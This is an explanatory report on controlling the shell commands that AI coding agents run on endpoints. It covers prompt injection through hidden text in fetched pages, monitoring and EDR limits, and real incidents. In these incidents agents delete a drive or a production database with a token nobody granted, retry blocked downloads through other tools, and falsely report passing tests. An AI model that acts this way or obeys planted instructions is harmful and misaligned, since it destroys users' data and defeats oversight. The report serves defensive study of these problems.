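# Controlling the System Commands That AI Agents Run on Computers

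## How an AI agent's command reaches the operating system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out step by step through tools. Many agents run on endpoints, which are computers such as laptops, workstations and servers. Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI are two such agents. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands in the shell, a text interface that people also use to start programs.

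A command from an AI agent can delete files, leak passwords or install unwanted software. An attacker can cause this through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction. An agent can also issue a hallucinated command, one based on a false assumption, without any attacker being involved. In both cases, the operating system receives an ordinary command from an ordinary user account. To stop it, security software has to act after the model produces the command and before the command changes the disk or the network.

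*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of conventional software and AI models. An agent usually consists of one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools, and the environment on which the tools act. Some tools only retrieve information, such as search results or the contents of a file, while others change the environment by writing files, sending emails or running commands. Programmers mostly fix the order of steps in conventional software in advance, but an agent's model can choose steps at run time, partly based on what it has just read. As a result, nobody can list beforehand the commands that a given request will produce.

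### The agent loop

The program that surrounds the model, here called the agent program, runs a loop. It sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, tool calls (requests to use a tool), or both. The agent program carries out the tool calls and sends back the results, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

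Anthropic illustrates the loop with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first turn, the model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, and gets back three failures. In the second, it requests the contents of two files, and in the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. The last turn is a message to the user that the bug is fixed. The user typed one line and no commands. A bigger job, such as restructuring a module, can chain dozens of tool calls.

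Whether a person reads a command before it runs depends on the agent's settings. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a classifier, a second automated check, reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Many commands in a default session therefore run without anyone reading them first. Users can switch to a manual mode that asks before file edits and shell commands.

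### One command, from request to result

Bash is a widely used shell on Linux and macOS. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who want to give the Claude model a shell, includes a short example in which a user asks for a Python script that fetches a joke from a web service. The model makes three tool calls. The first, `pip install requests`, installs a library for making web requests. The second writes the script to a file named `fetch_joke.py`. The third, `python fetch_joke.py`, runs the script.

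In the third call, the model's reply contains a short structured block with the tool's name, `bash`, and the command as a text string. Nothing has happened on the endpoint yet. The model cannot execute anything, and in this arrangement it does not run on the endpoint. The developer's application exchanges messages with it over the network. If the application discarded the block, the command would never run.

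The agent program reads the block and can apply its own checks. Claude Code, for example, compares the command with lists of rules that determine whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Anthropic points out that the agent program, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt influence which commands the model requests, but not which ones the rules allow.

If the command passes, the agent program hands the string to the shell. The shell separates the program's name from its arguments, fills in variables, and sets up any pipes or redirections that connect programs and files. One string can therefore start several programs, though this one starts only one. On Linux, the shell copies itself with a system call named `fork`, and the copy replaces itself with the Python program through another, `execve`. The Python program then runs as a child process of the shell, which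 is itself a child of the agent program. Security tools record these relations as a process tree, which makes it possible to trace a command back to an agent.

A running process can access a file or the network only by making a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a system call. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) names the calls that matter most for monitoring agents on Linux: `openat2` opens a file, `connect` opens a network connection, and `execve` starts a program. Python opens the script, loads the requests library from disk, and connects to the joke server. If the kernel grants these calls, some of their effects are irreversible. Software can restore an overwritten file from a backup, but it cannot take back data that has left the machine.

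Finally, the process prints its output. The application collects this text, including any error messages, and returns it to the model as the result of the tool call. The model receives only this text, so if a script sent a file to a stranger and then printed "done", the model would receive only "done". The text then becomes part of the model's input for its next step.

Agent programs differ in how they treat the shell between commands, which matters to anyone reading the records afterwards. The application in the joke example keeps a single bash process alive, so a variable set by one command is still there for the next. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts a separate process for each command and carries over the working directory within the project, but not environment variables. In either design, a command can depend on what came before it. For example, `rm -rf build` deletes a folder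 named build and everything inside it, so the same command may be routine in one directory and disastrous in another.

### Whose rights the command has

The operating system runs every process under a user account, and a child process normally inherits its parent's account. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal therefore runs under that developer's account, and so does every command it issues. Microsoft's documentation for its security product Defender for Endpoint describes local agents as running with user privileges, and Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the agent can do whatever they could do from the command line.

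The kernel checks whether the account may open a file, but not whether a person or a model chose to open it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists some of the files an agent can therefore reach on a developer's machine: the keys in the `~/.ssh` folder, which give access to other computers; `.env` files, which often hold passwords for online services; and source code. The agent can also write to startup files such as `~/.zshrc`, and whatever it adds to them will run the next time the user opens a terminal.

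An ordinary account usually cannot replace system files without an administrator's password, and the shell session in the joke example cannot answer a password prompt. These limits protect the operating system better than they protect the user, whose documents, keys and projects belong to the account the agent runs under.

### What a tool call leaves out

The command `python fetch_joke.py` contains no web address or other sign that the program will use the network. That information was in the previous tool call, as text to be written to a file. To prevent the connection, a control that judges each call separately would have had to block either the writing of a file that had not yet run or the running of a file whose contents were not included in that call. The code that makes the connection is in the requests library and appeared in none of the three calls.

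A more careful control could read the script before allowing it to run. This works for a dozen lines of Python, but less well when the script loads large libraries, builds further commands as it runs, or downloads code that was not on the machine during the check.

A Claude Code user can forbid the agent to read `.env`. The rule covers the agent's built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, such as `cat` and `head`, but Anthropic warns that it does not cover a Python or Node script that opens the file itself. NVIDIA notes more generally that an application can inspect a tool call and its arguments beforehand but cannot monitor a subprocess once it is running. Attackers commonly exploit this, it adds, by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. An agent can also bypass a rule this way by accident, because agents often write and run short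 scripts in normal work.

### What an EDR product does

Most organisations that manage their computers centrally already have software that monitors processes. This software, called endpoint detection and response (EDR), records process, file and network events on an endpoint, raises alerts, and can block an action or cut the machine off from the network. In a memorandum to federal agencies, the White House (2021) defined EDR as continuous real-time monitoring and collection of endpoint data combined with rule-based automated analysis and response.

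An EDR product has four parts. The first is a sensor on the endpoint that collects events. Microsoft builds the sensors for Defender for Endpoint into Windows 10 and 11, and says they gather data including running processes, network traffic, user behaviour and changes to the registry (the Windows database of settings). The second part is a set of rules that pick out suspicious events. Some rules match a known file, while behavioural rules match what a process does, such as a word processor starting a shell. The third part is analysis in the vendor's cloud, which compares the events with those from other machines and with information about known attackers. The fourth part is a set of response actions, such as ending a process, quarantining a file or isolating the computer. Some of these actions start automatically and others wait for an analyst.

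These parts can be used for prevention, where the product stops an action before it takes effect, or for detection, where it recognises and reports the action, possibly after it has finished. A late alert is still very useful against an intruder who spends days moving through a network. But a single agent command can delete a directory or upload a key in less than a second, and an alert after that serves mainly to limit what happens next.

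The same rule can often either block an action or only report it, depending on a setting. Microsoft's protection for local AI agents, released as a preview, has a block mode that stops what it detects and an audit mode that records the action and raises an alert but lets it continue. Microsoft advises customers to start in audit mode and check how accurate the detections are. Mistaken alerts waste an analyst's time, but they don't interrupt someone's work as mistaken blocks do.

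### Four places to stop a command

The path from request to effect offers four places where a control can intervene.

1. At the content the agent reads, a control can examine the user's prompt, files, web pages and earlier command output before the model turns any of it into a command.
2. At the tool call, it can examine the exact text of the proposed command and, depending on the agent, the conversation that led up to it.
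3. At the start of a process, it has the program's path, arguments, user account and ancestors in the process tree, including for programs that a script starts on its own.
4. At the system call, it has the particular file, network address or program that a running process has requested, whatever code produced the request.

The top of this list gives the most information about a command's purpose, and the bottom gives the most about its effects. In an example from Microsoft, a coding agent fetches a project's documentation, which contains hidden instructions to read the local `.env` file and post the contents to an outside address. A scan of the documentation can find these instructions. The tool call may contain a plain command that names both the file and the address, or only the name of a script. At the system call level, a process opens `.env` and connects to a server. Those two calls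 don't distinguish the theft from a legitimate program reading its own password file and logging in to a service.

Most existing products act either within the agent's loop or at the operating system. Microsoft's agent protection inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses through hooks, which are points in the loop where an outside program can examine an action and stop it. It therefore works only with agents that provide hooks, and Microsoft lists two, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Conventional EDR sensors and sandboxes work at the level of the process and below, and need no cooperation from the agent. A sandbox is a limit set by the operating system on what a process can reach. Anthropic notes that this limit holds even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

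Zheng and colleagues' monitor reads an agent's traffic with its model, records process starts and system calls, and links the two by process tree, timing and matching text such as file names. In a staged attack, an agent told to build a C project followed a hidden instruction to send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. The monitor captured 521 events and merged them into 37, from which a second language model concluded that the actions did not fit the stated task. This was a single demonstration of detection, with no figure for false alarms and no attempt to block the command. The event count still gives an idea of how much low-level activity one short request can generate.

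An agent can also continue after one of its commands is blocked. When a rule blocks a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call. Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries a different approach or explains that it could not proceed. If the kernel refuses a system call, the program usually prints an error such as "Permission denied", which also goes back to the model. The agent may then run a harmless alternative or try another way to reach the same file.

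## Injected commands and hallucinated commands

An injected command results from an instruction that an attacker placed in the model's input. A hallucinated command results when the model treats something untrue as a fact, such as the existence of a folder that isn't there. We can call this a "false belief" without implying anything about whether models have beliefs as people do.

### How planted text becomes a command

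Kim and colleagues use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone puts instructions into a web page, document or other outside source that an agent later retrieves. The attacker needs neither access to the endpoint nor contact with the user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of what the user submits, such as text that the user copies into a prompt. Attackers can also hide instructions in the description of a third-party tool or in the notes that some agents keep between sessions.

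These attacks work because a language model receives everything as text. The agent program can label a passage as a tool's output, but the label is also just text, and nothing forces the model to ignore a command inside the passage. Microsoft states that local agents can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions.

In Microsoft's example of the documentation page, a developer asks a coding agent a question about a project, and the agent fetches the project's documentation. The page contains an instruction to post the contents of the local `.env` file to an outside address, in a form that a person viewing the page in a browser would probably miss, such as white text on a white background. On its next turn, the model treats the instruction as part of its task and requests a command that carries it out. One call to `curl`, a common data-transfer program, would be enough.

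The instruction entered through a tool response, so checking the developer's question or the request to fetch the page would find nothing wrong. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent loop into eight stages. The hidden text arrives at the observation stage, when the agent reads the result of an action, and takes effect at a later action selection stage, when the model picks its next tool call. A control can act between these two stages, which is where Microsoft's Defender catches the injection in the example.

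The attack leaves a lot of evidence. If the agent program keeps a full log, it contains the hidden passage and is a better record than the page, which the attacker can edit afterwards. The process tree connects `curl` to the agent. The endpoint's file and network events show a process opening `.env` and connecting to an address, and analysts can search for that address in other computers' records. When Defender detects the injection, it raises a "Suspicious AI prompt injection" alert that includes the process tree, and groups the alert with related activity.

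Microsoft offers this as an illustration rather than an incident, but similar events are on record. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) cites a registry entry about a poisoned software package that contained instructions for coding agents to search for secrets and send them out.

### How a false belief becomes a command

Kim and colleagues count hallucination among the risks that language models pose even when they aren't used as agents, and argue that autonomy and access to an environment magnify its impact. If a chatbot invents a folder, a person still has to type the command that relies on it, whereas an agent can issue that command itself, followed by several more that depend on the first.

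An early public case involved Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked it to rename a directory and move the contents into a new subdirectory. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the directory it was working in, and proposed creating the new directory first and then moving the files. It ran `mkdir` to create the directory, but the command failed and the agent continued as if it had succeeded.

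A move command generally treats a destination that doesn't exist as a new name for the file. The first file would therefore take the name of the missing directory, and each later file would replace the one before it. This fits the database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, which reports that the moves overwrote all but one of the files. The account is Gupta's own, and it appears in the database as an allegation. Each command in the sequence was ordinary, and the plan would have worked if the directory had existed.

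A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported the same kind of loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a post on Cursor's public forum. The user had asked the agent to bulk rename images on a Mac. The agent wrote a loop that relied on `BASH_REMATCH`, a variable in which the bash shell stores the parts of a name that match a pattern. The Mac was running a different shell, zsh, where the variable stayed empty, so every image received the same new name and about 883 files became one. The agent otherwise followed the user's instructions, leaving about 250 other files in the folder alone.

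A false belief can also start with the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, lost his production system (the live one that customers use) after a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat it as a duplicate that was safe to delete. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he wanted a second project to share network infrastructure with the first to save money, and calls this his first mistake. He also told readers that he had let the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish, which removed the checks that should have prevented the loss.

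### The empty folder and the C: drive

A case from June 2026 shows more of the mechanics, because the victim recovered the agent's records. The developer published them on Cursor's forum as *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. On 15 June, the developer asked the agent to move a project folder from the Windows desktop to the D: drive. Cursor's auto-run setting was on, so the agent could run shell commands without asking. The move succeeded. The agent then set out to delete the old folder, which was now empty, and issued a command of this form:

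`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"<path of the old folder>\""`

Here `cmd` starts the older of the two standard Windows shells, and `rmdir` removes a folder. The option `/s` includes everything inside the folder, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The path is inside two nested pairs of quotation marks. According to the developer, the nested marks broke the path, and `rmdir` received the top of the C: drive as its target. The paths in the output begin with a bare backslash, which Windows reads as the top of the current drive. A backslash meant to escape a quotation mark probably became the target.

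The command deleted about 200 GB, including much of the installed software, and the developer had to reinstall Windows. The agent had described the command as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". The agent was right about the folder, including that the folder was empty, but wrong about what its command would do.

The developer reconstructed most of this account from saved files with the help of another AI model. A Cursor employee replied that it matched known behaviour on Windows, where `cmd.exe` can resolve such a path incorrectly and act on a different folder than the agent intended. A second user reported the same fault in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*. Cursor's staff confirmed there that the path can resolve to the root of the drive and that the command bypasses the Recycle Bin.

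The evidence differs greatly from that in the documentation example. The conversation contained no hostile text, and the command contacted no outside address. The output revealed the fault. Removing one empty folder normally prints nothing, but this command printed about 95 KB of file names, many marked "access denied". In its next step, too late to help, the model noted that a quoting problem had caused `rmdir` to delete the top of the C: drive, and that the move had succeeded.

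According to Cursor's log, folders that Cursor was watching disappeared 13 and 22 minutes after the command's timestamp. This suggests that the deletion ran for some time and that ending the process early might have saved part of the disk. The developer noticed the damage about an hour after the command began.

Cursor's audit records had two gaps. Cursor recorded no decision by the user for the shell commands around the fatal deletion, although it had recorded that the user accepted a file deletion the agent made with a built-in tool one step earlier. Its table of files deleted by AI also had no entry for the event, because the table covers only deletions made with the built-in tool in folders under Git version control. The fuller records survived because the command happened not to delete Cursor's data folders. Events that an EDR product had already sent to its vendor's cloud would have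 survived even if the command had deleted those folders.

### A step nobody authorised

Some harmful commands are neither clearly injected nor clearly hallucinated. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

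To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent used the token in a single `curl` command to send Railway a request to delete a volume. That volume held production data and the backups that Railway stored with it.

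Railway's account agrees on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the command and the token found on the user's machine, and writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. But Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or resources. Abdelwahab lists types limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token made it hard to tell which type to pick. When Crane wrote his post, the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data. It also changed its interface for programs, which had deleted volumes immediately, while the web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion.

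When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That would be a false belief like the one in the Gemini CLI case, where the moves would have been exactly what the user wanted if the belief had been true. But even if the PocketOS agent had guessed correctly, it would still have destroyed a volume that nobody had asked it to touch, with a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose. This difference matters when choosing controls, because giving the agent better information about its surroundings would have saved Gupta's files, while PocketOS also needed a limit on what the agent could do.

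The agent kept to the user's goal of getting staging to work throughout, so an unauthorised step like this is hard to recognise from the goal alone. Written rules do not reliably prevent such steps either. In its explanation, the agent quoted standing instructions against guessing and against destructive commands that the user had not requested.

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported a similar earlier case in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. Such behaviour is not limited to these two products. According to Beno, an OpenAI system card (a document describing a model's behaviour and risks) describes agents as careless with actions beyond the task's scope and deceptive when reporting them.

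### How the cases differ for a defender

The documentation page, the empty folder and the PocketOS deletion leave different things for security software to find.

| | Documentation page | Empty folder | PocketOS volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in the agent's input | Yes, in the fetched page | No | None reported |
| Outside destination | Yes, the attacker's address | No | Yes, the company's own hosting provider |
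| Reversible | No, though the owner can replace the passwords | Largely not | Yes, with the provider's help |
| Agent's stated reason | May repeat the attacker's pretext | Right about the aim, wrong about the effect | Given afterwards, as a guess |

Sending data to an outside server is not strong evidence of an attack. The PocketOS agent read a secret from a local file and sent it to an outside server, and an agent obeying the documentation page would do the same. The two cases differ in who owns the server. Developers' machines contact hosting providers all day, so a list of suspicious addresses would not have included Railway's. The deletion took place on Railway's computers, so the endpoint's records would show little more than a short-lived `curl` process and a connection.

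Whether the damage can be reversed depends mostly on where the data was and who else had a copy. Railway restored the PocketOS database, and Amazon's cloud support helped Grigorev recover his. The user who lost the 883 images found no local snapshots. A Cursor employee suggested recovery software, since renaming a file does not necessarily overwrite its contents on the disk, and rated the odds of success as medium. Backups don't help with data sent to an attacker, but replacing the exposed passwords quickly limits what the attacker can do with them.

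The agent's stated reason is even less dependable. In the empty-folder example, the description matched the command text, so a control that compared the two would have detected no mismatch. In an injection, the planted text can supply a harmless-sounding reason along with the instruction. Later explanations are also model output, and they can be accurate, as the note about the quoting problem was, or quite wrong. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of a Google coding tool reported that the agent had announced new files and passing tests when none of the files existed on the disk. An investigator can use an agent's explanation to decide where to look, but should check it against process and file records.

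### Scanning the content and checking the action

A prompt injection scanner checks the agent's input and output for instructions meant to redirect it. In the empty-folder example, this text was the developer's request, the agent's own commands and the results of a successful move, none of which came from an attacker. A perfect scanner would have reported nothing, and a less accurate one could have stopped the command only by raising a false alarm. The same is true of the Gemini CLI case, where the important fact was that a command had failed.

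Despite this, most defensive work targets injection attacks, according to a survey of 274 papers on agents and security by Shahriar and colleagues. The survey also found that most defences intervene before the model does its computation, while a minority monitor afterwards. Security researchers naturally study attackers, but an organisation that buys only the defences they have developed may not be protected against its own agents' mistakes.

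Checking an action means judging what a command would do, and that judgment can be the same whatever caused the command. A rule blocking any command that reads a password file and sends the contents elsewhere would apply to the documentation example. A rule requiring a person's approval for forced deletion of whole folders would have paused the `rmdir` command, and one covering the permanent deletion of stored data would have paused the call to Railway. Beno's set of rules for coding agents includes 23 that block an action or ask the user and that a model can judge from the tool call alone. Its rule against acting on planted instructions needs additional context.

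Whether a check catches a harmful command depends on what it examines. The text of the `rmdir` command contained the path of the correct folder, so a rule that allowed deletions inside the user's project folders could have let it through. Checking new processes would have revealed nothing more, because `rmdir` is built into `cmd.exe` and does not start a process of its own. Only the deletions themselves showed that the command was deleting files across the whole drive. Lists of dangerous commands also have gaps. Cursor's staff say its optional protection against file deletion mainly catches the Unix command `rm`.

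The loss of the 883 images would have been even harder to prevent, since the agent used no deletion command. It used `mv`, which moves and renames files in many harmless scripts. A control would have had to work out the new names in advance and detect that they were all the same. Cursor's staff recommend that users have the agent print all the planned renames, then check by hand that each target is unique before running the command. In the Gemini CLI case, checking that the destination directory existed before the first move would have been enough.

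For injected commands, scanning the content an agent reads still has one advantage over checking the commands it runs. If hidden text on a page tells the agent to write a script that steals data, the command that runs the script reveals little, but a scan of the page could find the instruction before the model writes any code.

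## Why tools built for malware misread agent commands

Endpoint security products check what programs do. Vendors designed them to find malware (programs written to do harm) and to spot the habits of intruders who break into a computer. A harmful agent command may involve neither malware nor an intruder, so the products an organisation already owns may not catch it.

### Four ways to recognise an attack

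The oldest method uses file signatures. A vendor analyses a malicious program and extracts a signature that identifies it, such as a distinctive run of bytes or a hash (a short value computed from the file's contents). The vendor's software then compares files on the endpoint with a list of these signatures. This is fast and rarely wrong about a known file, but it misses programs that nobody has analysed yet.

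Reputation fills part of that gap. The vendor scores a file by how many customers run it, how long it has been in circulation and who published it. A publisher can digitally sign a program, which proves where it came from and that nobody has altered it since. An unsigned program that first appeared an hour ago gets a low score even if no analyst has looked at it.

Behavioural rules can catch a program that no vendor has seen before. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on Windows computers, gives the example of one process injecting code into another. Many vendors sort their rules by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. These tactics include credential access (stealing passwords and keys) and persistence (arranging to survive a restart).

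These rules get context from the process tree, which shows which program started which. PowerShell, the newer of the two standard Windows shells, is routine when an administrator opens it from a terminal but alarming when a word processor starts it while showing an email attachment.

Behaviour matters more than it used to because many intruders no longer bring malware with them. In its Global Threat Report, the security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 were malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. Intruders logged in with valid credentials and moved through connections the victim trusted. These figures come from one vendor's detections and do not measure how often agents misbehave. But the report also describes attackers who injected prompts into legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations to produce commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

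### The same methods on an agent's command

Consider again the documentation page whose hidden text leads a coding agent to send the local `.env` file to an attacker with `curl`.

If an attacker's sentence on a web page gets an agent to run `curl` from the shell, a signature scan would find nothing malicious. The agent program, the shell and `curl` are all clean, and the sentence itself never runs as a program. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's blog post on Microsoft's agent protection, points out that such an attack may involve no malware, exploit or suspicious program on the disk.

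Reputation makes the command look safer than it is. A well-known company publishes the agent, and `curl` comes with Windows and macOS. Many agents run inside `node.exe` or `python.exe`, legitimate interpreters that execute any script they receive. Canale and Soulis note that a signature on such a program identifies its publisher but not what the program is doing. The attacker's web address might have a bad reputation, but only if someone has already reported it.

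A behavioural rule against reading a password file and then connecting to the internet would also match ordinary logins. Agents and the developers who use them both edit files, install packages, run tests and open encrypted connections all day.

The process tree is more useful, because it shows that `curl` descends from the agent. However, every command the agent runs has the same ancestry, including the hundreds that the developer wanted. Zheng and colleagues observe that a monitor limited to system events cannot tell an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Some products don't label the process as an agent. In Microsoft's announcement of its agent protection, *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) writes that local agents run as ordinary processes and leave analysts little context for working out what an agent did. Microsoft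 was selling a product to address this problem, but the description fits how operating systems record processes.

The user account is no help either. Security teams often catch intruders because an account logs in from a strange country or at four in the morning. But an agent runs under the account of a real user, who logged in normally on the usual laptop and started the agent on purpose.

### Behavioural twins

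Canale and Soulis make the problem precise. They describe the observable footprint of a running program *p* as a pair:

*x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))*

The first part, *β*, is behaviour, such as the shape of the process tree and the number and timing of connections. The second part, *ι*, is identity, such as the name of the software and of the service it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β(a) = β(b)* but *ι(a) ≠ ι(b)*. A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give *f(a) = f(b)*, so if *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, it flags either both or neither.

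The researchers call this statement trivial, and it would matter little if twins were rare. To see what happens in practice, they ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads on one Windows workstation, five times each. They made three of the harmless workloads twins by pointing an agent script at a service with no AI, such as a public index of software packages. They then tried a simple rule that flags any interpreter with an open encrypted web connection and a shell among its child or grandchild processes.

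The rule caught 9 of the 12 agents, but it also flagged all three twins and an ordinary `npm install`, the command developers use to add JavaScript packages to a project. A broader version caught one more agent and flagged the same four harmless workloads. Outside the staged workloads, it also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer on the same machine.

The test was small and used deliberately simple rules. Canale and Soulis accept that a richer detector might separate agents from their twins, for example by measuring the delay between a model's reply and the next command. They were also trying to detect agents, which is a different and easier task than finding harmful commands. Checking identity as well as behaviour separates agents from their twins, since a connection to a model provider can be told apart from one to a package index. But an unauthorised command can have the same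 behaviour and identity as an authorised one.

If Crane had asked his agent to delete the PocketOS storage volume, for example, the same `curl` program would have sent the same request to the same server with the same token. The process records would be identical to those of the unwanted deletion, because the two deletions differ only in what Crane had asked for.

### From "malicious" to "authorised"

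Canale and Soulis conclude that the relevant question about an agent is whether the organisation has authorised it, rather than whether its behaviour is malicious. A similar question applies to each command, because an approved agent can still do something nobody approved.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run, argues that existing policy systems can determine whether an action is permitted. They cannot determine whether it makes sense given what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. To judge that, Errico would have the checking software keep the following evidence for each session:

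- the user's original request
- the actions the agent has already taken, and what its tools returned
- the sensitivity of the data it has read
- the accounts and resources that have come up
- the identities involved, meaning the person, the service account or credential, the particular agent session, and the privileges each had at the time

A rule evaluates the proposed action *a* together with the accumulated context *C*. After each step, the software updates *C* with the action, its output and any signals derived from them, such as how far the agent has moved from the original request.

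In one of Errico's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the quarter's sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database and then prepares an email to an outside partner. Policy allows the agent to query databases and send email, and neither action is suspicious alone, but together they look like a leak when compared with the request. Context can also show that an action is harmless. Deleting database records looks dangerous until the session shows that the user asked the agent to clean up test data.

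At PocketOS, this evidence would have raised doubts about both the deletion and the borrowed token, but no single system held all of it. The user's request was in the agent's conversation, and only Railway's systems could confirm which volume the API call would delete. An EDR product has only the process and file events from the endpoint.

An attacker can also forge the authorisation. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested this with 8,400 emails of the kind an agent might read at work. Some emails claimed an authority that the user had never granted, while neutral versions had the same professional text except for one clause. Two prompt injection classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROC scores between 0.43 and 0.59 on the whole set. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random authority-claiming email above a random neutral one,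 so random guessing would score 0.5.

These classifiers learned in training to find phrases such as "ignore all instructions". The emails contained none, so the test was outside the classifiers' intended use. The test still matters for defenders, because an attacker can leave such phrases out. Only comparing the email with what the user had delegated to the agent could expose the false claim.

Authorisation is a less complete test for hallucinated commands. In the empty-folder case, checking the command against the request might well have led to its approval, because removing the old folder was a plausible last step of the move. Errico also warns that a control may permit an action based on its expected output without accounting for its actual effects. His specification sets out requirements but reports no tests of a working system, so it supports collecting this evidence more than it supports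 any claim about how well the evidence would work.

### What Sophos recorded in June 2026

*When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security vendor Sophos, provides some evidence of how existing rules respond to agents. It uses seven days of data from June 2026, collected by the behavioural engine of Sophos' endpoint product on Windows, and covers rules triggered by processes that AI agents had started. The analysts counted unique machines instead of events so that an agent that repeated the same forbidden action would not dominate the figures.

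Sophos has blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which only record activity that may be worth tracking. The hits from the two types look very different.

| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution (running code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding security tools) | Under 5% | 38.5% |
| Command and control (communicating with a compromised machine) | Under 5% | 34.0% |

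According to Sophos, the silent hits come from agents making network calls, starting child processes and using command-line patterns that overlap with attackers' patterns. The blocking hits are more specific, and most involve stored passwords.

A single rule produced 42.6% of the blocking hits for credential access. It fires when a process uses the Windows Data Protection API to decrypt credentials saved by a browser. The API encrypts data for a user account, and programs running under that account can use it to decrypt the data. Sophos traced an example to GStack, an add-on that gives coding agents extra skills, including one for controlling a browser. Claude Code invoked that skill, which started `browse.exe`, then `node.exe` and finally PowerShell. The PowerShell command used the API to decrypt browser data and returned the result. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, since the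 agent was automating a browser session, but says the rule was right to fire.

In a more suspicious example, Claude Code ended a series of browser processes and then ran a Python script named `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, which accessed the browser's stored credentials. The activity record also shows the command `cmdkey /list`, which lists the entries in Credential Manager, where Windows keeps saved logins. The agent was running with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off its requests for permission. Sophos writes that this activity would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. The user may have been recovering a lost password, or may not have known about the activity. An analyst could probably tell which from the user's request to the agent, but not from a process tree.

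In Sophos' persistence example, Cursor used PowerShell to write a script into the Windows startup folder. Programs in that folder run each time the user logs in, so malware often puts itself there. The script's name suggested that it launched an application called EZConvert. Sophos blocked the action and could not confirm its purpose without the script's contents.

In the repeated-download case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer with `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing security certificates that can also download files. Attackers often misuse it because it is already on every Windows machine. Sophos blocked the command, and one second later Codex tried again with a different output path. About ten minutes later it tried several more variations. It then switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows tool that attackers use for downloads, and a different rule blocked that.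 All of these commands pointed to the real Python website.

This kind of persistence used to suggest a human intruder, because a simple malicious script fails when its command fails, while a human looks for another way in. Sophos notes that harmless agents now also routinely try another approach when a command fails.

A feature called Adaptive Attack Protection accounted for 4.1% of the blocking hits. In every case Sophos examined, the agent was trying to run a program that had a low reputation score but did not appear malicious. Agents also set off a rule that Sophos wrote more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell hidden by a particular way of formatting text, because agents write PowerShell in a similar style. Sophos has adjusted the rule.

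These figures come from one vendor's customers in one week, on one operating system. Sophos calls them a first pass and says the shift in what its rules catch is not large yet. The percentages are shares of the hits, so they don't show how many agents triggered a rule or what fraction of all agent commands did. They also leave out harmful commands that didn't trigger any rule. The sample shows that ordinary agent work sets off rules meant for attackers, but it is not enough to calculate a false-positive rate or a detection rate.

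### A year of investigated cases

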